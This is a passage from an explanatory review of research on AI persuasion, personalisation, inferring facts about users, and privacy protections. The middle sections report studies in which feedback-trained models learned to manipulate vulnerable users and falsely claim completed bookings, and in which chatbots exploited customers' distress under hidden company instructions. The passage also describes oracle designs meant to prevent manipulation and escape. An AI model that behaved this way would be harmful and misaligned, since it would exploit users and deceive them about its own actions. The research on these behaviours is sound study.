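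The 81% compares GPT-4 with humans, so it doesn't measure the benefit of tailoring. That benefit is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which the original paper reported as significant. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi and his co-authors, explains that they had made a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from -3% to +128%, so the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to more than double the odds.

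*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which came out a month after the correction, still misreports the 81% figure as the gain over a persuader with no personal data.

### Experiments that found little or none

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages of about 200 words on 8,587 Americans. Some people read a message that GPT-4 had fitted to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, occupation and party. Others read a generic message or one fitted to the wrong facts, and a control group read no message.

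Compared with the control group, correctly fitted messages raised support for the position by 4.83 percentage points, generic messages by 6.20 and wrongly fitted messages by 3.12. The generic message's lead over the correctly fitted one could easily be due to chance, but its lead over the wrongly fitted one was statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no clear difference.

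The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of each group, which could put off its actual members. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that their result doesn't rule out that tailoring can work.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on immigration and school teaching. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 tried to change people's opinions with a generic message, a message fitted to the reader's background and views, or a six-turn argument. All three shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between methods, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

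The largest test appeared in the journal *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. They compared the benefit of this information with that of other changes:

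| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

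The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, and using information about the person added about a twentieth to that change. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals fitted to the wrong kind of reader did worse than other appeals in both studies, but correctly fitted appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second. The researchers think the studies differed because the writers in the second addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several groups.

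*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested AI assistants on 407 people, using a fictional scenario they had no prior opinions about. Even without personalisation, the assistant tended to persuade people more than an expert did. The features that changed the assistant's persuasiveness had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments with language models still use the same message for everybody, so pooling the evidence doesn't yet help much in measuring the effect of fitting an answer to its reader.

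### Why the results differ

The table includes only comparisons between tailored and untailored messages from the same kind of persuader.

| Study | What the persuader knew | Form | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Single ad | +0.43 on a seven-point scale for Rome, no clear effect for trainers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Single message | -1.4 percentage points, not significant |
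| Argyle and colleagues | Background and opinions | Single message | No clear effect |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts | Live debate | +49% in odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and other facts, depending on the method | Conversation | +0.43 percentage points |

Many of the more impressive results come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. An ad for introverts may put an extravert off, so this comparison adds the harm of a bad match to the benefit of a good one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly fitted messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly fitted ones but 1.4 points worse than generic ones, so without the generic messages, tailoring could have appeared to work.

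The kind of information also matters. Matz's team used personality scores, while the political experiments relied mostly on demographic facts, which may reveal little about what would convince a particular person. Tappin and colleagues (2023) did find an advantage for tailored political messages on some issues. They tested messages in advance and chose those that worked best on each kind of person, so they did not have to rely on a language model to predict what would persuade, for example, a young Democrat.

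How much fitting an answer to its reader helps may also depend on the subject. An advertiser can sell a weekend in Rome as nightlife to one person and as ancient ruins to another, but on a subject like sanctions on China, the same few facts may work best on almost everyone.

Even a model given no profile of a person can learn about them from the conversation. People in the *Science* experiment had an average of seven turns with the model, and it could fit its arguments to whatever they wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much the additional information helped beyond that, not the full benefit of knowing the reader.

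In nearly all the experiments with language models, the information about people came from their own survey answers. A system that had to infer the same facts from people's questions would get many wrong, and would probably gain even less from this kind of tailoring.

A more skilled system might gain more from personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that personalisation only adds options, because a persuader who knows something about the reader can always ignore it and send the generic message. If GPT-4 did worse with personal information, that suggests it used the information badly. Most of these results come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and current models may use such information better.

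### From a correct guess to a changed opinion

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the accuracy of a guess affects the influence it brings. Suppose a chatbot has one version of an argument for extraverts and another for introverts. Compared with a generic version, the right one shifts the reader's opinion by 4 more points and the wrong one by 4 fewer. The chatbot's guesses have an r of 0.4, so 63% of them are right. On average, tailoring gains:

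0.63 × 4 − 0.37 × 4 = 1.04 points

The guess is right nearly two-thirds of the time, but the gain is only about a quarter of what perfect guesses would bring. At the 53% accuracy found for ordinary use of an assistant, the gain would be about a quarter of a point.

More generally, if a guess is right with probability p, a match gains g points and a mismatch loses l, then:

average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

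Tailoring helps on average only when p, the chance that the chatbot has read the person correctly, is greater than l/(g + l), where g is the gain from a match and l is the loss from a mismatch. If a match still raised the score by 4 points but a mismatch lowered it by 8 instead of 4, the chatbot would need to be right more than 67% of the time. At 63%, tailoring would lose 0.44 points on average, so the chatbot would do better to send most people the generic version and tailor only when it was confident. For extreme predictions, which are right 81% of the time, tailoring would gain 1.7 points on average.

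The calculation treats everyone as either an extravert or an introvert, but people near the middle, where most wrong guesses fall, may hardly care which version they read. If the effect instead grows in proportion to a person's distance from the middle, and still averages 4 points when every guess is right, the average gain is 4 × r, or 1.6 points. The simpler calculation would then underestimate the gain by about a third.

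This estimate of the gain could also be too high, because it assumes that the chatbot knows what persuades extraverts. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, even when GPT-4 had accurate facts about its readers, its messages were no more persuasive than generic ones.

### When the reader replies

The calculation's biggest problem is that it allows the chatbot only one message. Suppose the chatbot first tells the tenant that settling would end the quarrel, and the tenant asks, "how soon would i get the money if i said yes". The chatbot now has a good reason to switch to the argument about quick payment.

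Suppose the chatbot judges from a reply whether its argument suited the reader, and is right 80% of the time (again an invented figure). If it switches versions whenever the first seems to have failed, its second message will suit 80% of readers, and the average gain for that message will rise from 1.04 points to 2.4. After three independent replies, it would choose the right version for about 90% of readers, and the average gain would be about 3.2 points.

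These later figures would be the same if the chatbot had started without a guess about the reader's personality, so the profile helps only with the first message in this example. That may be one reason extra information about people added so little in the *Science* experiment.

The gains would probably be smaller in real conversations, because a bad first answer may do lasting harm, several replies may repeat the same clue, and some people will leave before the chatbot has learned anything.

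There is still limited evidence on how adjusting to a reader's replies affects persuasion. In the *Science* experiment, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, but the conversations also lasted longer and gave the model more opportunity to present facts. Argyle's team found no such advantage for its six-turn arguments.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, gives examples of models fitting their arguments to the person. In one, a person objects that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model infers that practical points will work better than principles and explains what protests achieve, and the person reconsiders. This example was chosen to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often models succeed.

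*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adjusted to people's passing states. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In about half the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size at each turn, along with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of these 47 conversations and in 12 of the other 46.

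Before people knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points. But these conversations always came second, so tiredness or practice could explain the change.

The experiment can't show that the bodily measurements made the chatbot more persuasive. In the comparison conversations, the chatbot had neither the measurements nor the instructions to infer the person's state, so the instructions alone may have helped. The researchers also didn't check whether the chatbot inferred people's states correctly.

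Most of these experiments also last only minutes, while some people consult the same chatbot for years. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which access to past conversations made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool, but had no measurable effect on their social or emotional health. Seeing a chatbot as a friend could make people more willing to take its advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

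### Finding the people who can be manipulated

The average effect understates the danger if only a few people are easy to manipulate. Suppose tailoring shifted the opinions of 2% of readers by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else. The average gain would be 0.4 points, about the same as in the *Science* experiment. A system that could recognise those readers would have a lot of influence over them, and hardly anyone else would see anything wrong.

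Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can teach a model to do this without anyone intending it. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The model gave safe answers at first but soon learned to encourage them.

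The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond in this way. The background information on these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest appeared independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and kept giving proper advice to nearly everyone else. The same happened when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. The model could get the most approval by treating the two groups differently, though nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable users.

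The harm was also hard to detect and prevent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In another, where a booking tool kept failing, the model trained without the filter learned to tell users falsely that it had booked their tickets. Filtering stopped most of the lying, but the model trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking instead.

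These results come from small models and simulated users, and the background information gave the model clearer clues than most real questions would. They show that training on approval can create targeted manipulation, but not how well such manipulation would work on people.

More recent research shows that models will also exploit people's troubles when instructed to, even without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as company chatbots in 540 everyday decisions, such as whether an airline customer should take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then gave it a hidden instruction from the company to promote the other one.

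The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight, and the other that it wasn't an issue. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. One model presented the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, although the refund was worth far more.

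Among the nine open models, the hidden instruction raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. For anxious customers, the extra increase was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. The models exploited customers slightly less when the customers said they didn't understand the subject than when they said they did.

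That last result may be misleading. Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if at least one sentence openly used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, so they would have missed a model that took advantage of a customer's ignorance by leaving something out. The customers also stated their troubles outright, so the experiment doesn't test whether models would exploit something they had to infer.

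GPT-6.1-sol, one of the OpenAI models in the test, promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies, however the instruction was worded, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

The study also measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show what customers would have done. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which had 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and people still rated them as helpful. That increase reflects everything the advisers did to persuade people, so it can't show how much came from fitting the advice to each person.

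## Can questioners keep a system from learning about them?

The airline customer who told a company's chatbot that money was tight could have asked about the refund without mentioning it. Other clues are harder to leave out, because people don't notice many of them and a useful answer depends on some, such as the subject of the question. Questioners can disguise their style, remove details and avoid building up a history. Designers can also limit how much a system benefits from information about its users.

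### Disguising style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether untrained people could hide their writing style from programs that measure it. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing they had done earlier. They then described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and narrated their day in imitation of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The programs' accuracy fell from over 95% to about the level of guessing.

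The original experiment probably overstated this effect, according to Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. The high starting accuracy came from tests on people's earlier writing, in which each person often returned to the same subjects, so a program could use the subject as well as the style. A new essay on a set topic removes that help even if the writer disguises nothing. The replication therefore added a control group who described their neighbourhoods in their normal style. With ten possible authors, the results were:

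| What the writer did | Correct author identified |
|---|---|
| Wrote normally | 37% |
| Wrote normally, and software translated the text into Japanese and back | 24% |
| Imitated McCarthy | 22% |
| Tried to hide their style in any way they liked | 14% |
| (Random guessing) | 10% |

Disguise still helped a lot, but the disguised texts were single essays of about 500 words. Someone who consults a chatbot every day would have to keep up the disguise for years. A consistent disguise would also make the person's questions easy to link to each other, even if they no longer resembled the person's emails.

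A language model can do the rewriting instead. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon make texts less recognisable while keeping their content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the writers. Opus's accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews and from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments. It barely changed on research papers, from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because a paper's ideas and references point to its authors whatever the wording. They did not test the rewrites on Claude Fable 5.2, which was better at naming writers, so the protection may be weaker against the best current models.

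Rewriting can also add misleading clues. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes a model that runs on the user's own computer and rewrites text in the voice of an invented person, with idioms and cultural references to match. The model made these people Brazilian more often than any other nationality. False clues might protect an anonymous blogger, but a tenant whose question was rewritten to sound Brazilian might get an answer based on Brazilian law.

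### Removing names and details

Changing the style of a question doesn't remove the facts in it. Many anonymisation tools black out names, addresses and similar details but miss facts that a reader can work out. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, deleting "25" doesn't hide their age.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses two language models to make a text reveal less about its writer. One tries to infer personal facts from the text and explains its reasoning. The other edits the clues that the first one used, and the two repeat the process on the new version. In a test on comments by 426 Reddit users, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the personal facts from the original comments, 66.3% after a standard Microsoft tool had blacked out details, and 41.6% after five rounds of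 the new method.

The method hid precise facts much better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still inferred the right country 46% of the time, but the right city only 1.3% of the time. GPT-4 could also guess well from the subject alone. In one case, the models had removed every mention of the writer being a woman from a comment about shades of lipstick, and GPT-4 still guessed her gender correctly. She would have had to write about something else to hide it.

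These results depend on the model making the inferences, and a stronger model than GPT-4 might find clues that GPT-4 missed. The editing also changed what the texts meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated how well the meaning was preserved at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The study edited Reddit comments, so it did not test whether an edited question still gets a useful answer.

Anyone who uses an online service to rewrite a question has to show that service the original. Staab's team found that Llama 3.1, an open model that people can run on their own machines, did almost as well as GPT-4.

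People are worse than the models at recognising what a comment reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments by the invented people in SynthPAI, each revealing one of eight personal facts, such as age or occupation. Participants recognised the exposed fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

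The researchers then told participants which fact was exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In one comment, an invented taxi driver said that people respected him more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still pointed to the job, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. ChatGPT failed on a comment about a ghost in a Munich palace because it removed the palace's name but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant succeeded by calling the place a local ghost story spot and the monarch a man.

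Participants mostly paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting words 63% and using more general terms 67%. The researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are higher than in the full study, but they are still useful for comparing methods. In real conversations, people would probably succeed less than 28% of the time, because nobody would tell them which fact they were exposing.

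### One question in four versions

Suppose a tenant in Australia, where a deposit is called a bond, types, "im a nurse at the hospital in geelong, my landlord dave wont give back my $1900 bond cos i left in month 9 of 12 when my marriage broke up, how do i make him pay without going to court". The tenant could make the question less revealing in three stages.

| Change | New question | Cost to the answer |
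|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | I am a nurse at the hospital in Geelong. My landlord, Dave, will not return my $1,900 bond because I left in month 9 of a 12-month lease, when my marriage ended. How can I make him pay without going to court? | Almost none |
| No names or unnecessary details | I rent in Victoria, Australia. My landlord will not return my $1,900 bond because I left in month 9 of a 12-month lease. How can I make him pay without going to court? | Small: it can't suggest free advice in Geelong or consider whether the end of a marriage affects what the tenant owes |
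| General terms only | What can a tenant do if a landlord keeps the deposit after the tenant leaves a lease early? | Large: it can't say which law applies or how much the tenant might recover, and it may recommend going to court |

The second change protects the tenant with the least loss to the answer. Geelong has about 300,000 people and Victoria about 7 million, so replacing the town with the state removes about 4.5 bits of identifying information. Leaving out the state and country would remove up to 10 more bits, but the answer depends on both. The tenant could instead ask for the rules in every Australian state and territory and read only the relevant part, which would hide the state but make the answer longer.

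Even the most general version shows that the person asking is probably a tenant, or is helping one, in a dispute about moving out early. A neutral question about what happens to deposits would hide which side the person is on, but it would also get a less useful answer, because tenants and landlords need different advice.

### Breaking up the history

Resetting the system after every question stops it from combining clues from different days, but people then have to repeat the relevant facts in each follow-up. Pasting in the previous answer also restores part of the history.

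Forgetting conversations doesn't remove what a model learned about people in training. Desai's team point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove it either. The company may also keep records that the model can't access, and users usually have no way to check.

People could also pool their questions by sharing one account. If 1,000 people are equally likely to have asked a question, the system needs about 10 bits of information to identify the asker. If the question mentions a town where only ten of them live, the system needs only about 3.3 more bits. A pool drawn from a single office would not hide what its members have in common, such as their employer. The system could try to sort the questions by writer, though the attempt to group anonymous WildChat conversations produced many errors.

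There is little direct evidence on how well pooling protects people, but it can produce errors. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT users, found that some inferences about a person came from what someone else had typed into a shared account. Such mix-ups may hide the person who typed, but they could also give one member of a pool answers fitted to another's illness or debts.

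An intermediary can pass on questions without saying who asked them, but this gives limited protection if the text stays the same, as the experiment with software developers showed. Putting every question into a standard form would give more protection. A form for tenants that offered ten types of problem, eight states and territories, and four reasons for leaving would allow only 320 different questions, so each would carry at most 8.3 bits of information. The form would also remove the tenant's style, asides and most presuppositions.

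The form would also exclude any problem its designers had not thought of. A human intermediary could ask the tenant what was missing and add only what mattered, but would then learn everything the tenant was trying to hide from the system. Delivering questions in batches would hide when each person asked, though the tenant would have to wait for an answer.

### Restricting the oracle's answers

Some oracle designs are meant to stop the system from using information about its readers, even if it has a lot. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two of these designs.

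A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that its designers consider safe. With five permitted answers, it can send at most 2.3 bits per answer. Because it doesn't write text, it can't adjust its tone to an anxious reader, invite the reader to confide in it or leave out an inconvenient fact. Its reward for each answer must also depend only on that answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

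Dividing a long answer between several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half, and the halves might combine into a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second.

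The choice of answer can still influence people. If the list for the tenant included "accept the landlord's offer" and "use the free dispute service", an oracle working for the landlord could choose the offer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the list to prevent the oracle from escaping, and an answer that doesn't help it escape could still cost the tenant $1,900.

A counterfactual oracle can write longer answers, but it gets a reward only when nobody reads them. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the prediction automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone sees its answer. A simple version of the reward is:

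reward = −I × (F − o)²

Here o is the oracle's prediction, F is what actually happens, and I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people read it. The highest possible reward is zero, so when the answer stays hidden, the oracle does best by predicting as accurately as it can. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them.

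The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect of publishing predictions with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would have made 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were not published, but remained wrong when they were.

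This can be an advantage when people ask about dangers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent those risks. An oracle that tried to make its published predictions come true might instead help bring the risks about. The paper also proposes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so everyone gets a real answer.

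A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score later. The tenant could ask how much of the bond the landlord will return, but probably not how to make him pay. If the system hides the answer, the tenant also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its prediction on how the tenant would react to the second's answer.

Neither design hides information about the questioner from the system. The low-bandwidth oracle has fewer ways to use that information, and the counterfactual oracle has less incentive to use it because its reward doesn't depend on how people react to answers they have read. Chatbots trained on user feedback, by contrast, are rewarded based on those reactions.

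### Seeing and correcting the inferences

People might also want to see what a system has inferred about them and decide what happens to those inferences. Monteiro's team built software that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and showed which messages each inference came from. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Half had caught the user's attention, and the software selected the rest as sensitive.

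Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and most were more curious than distressed. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

Mistakes also made people uncomfortable. The software had taken details from a pasted job advertisement as facts about one applicant and treated another person's single request as a habit. Participants wanted to correct such errors, keep some accurate inferences private and let others expire after a task ended. Some wanted to approve each use by an outside company. Participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers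 using them (2.58) or outside tools acting on them (2.34).

The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. The researchers' software made the inferences, so they don't show what ChatGPT had inferred. The accuracy ratings may also be too high, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves.

These controls would help most against mistakes and unwanted sharing, and less against the chatbot itself learning about its users. If the woman deleted the inference that she was isolated but the messages it came from remained, the system could infer it again. If she corrected it, she would give the system more accurate information about herself. If most people correct wrong inferences, even leaving it alone might be evidence that it was right.
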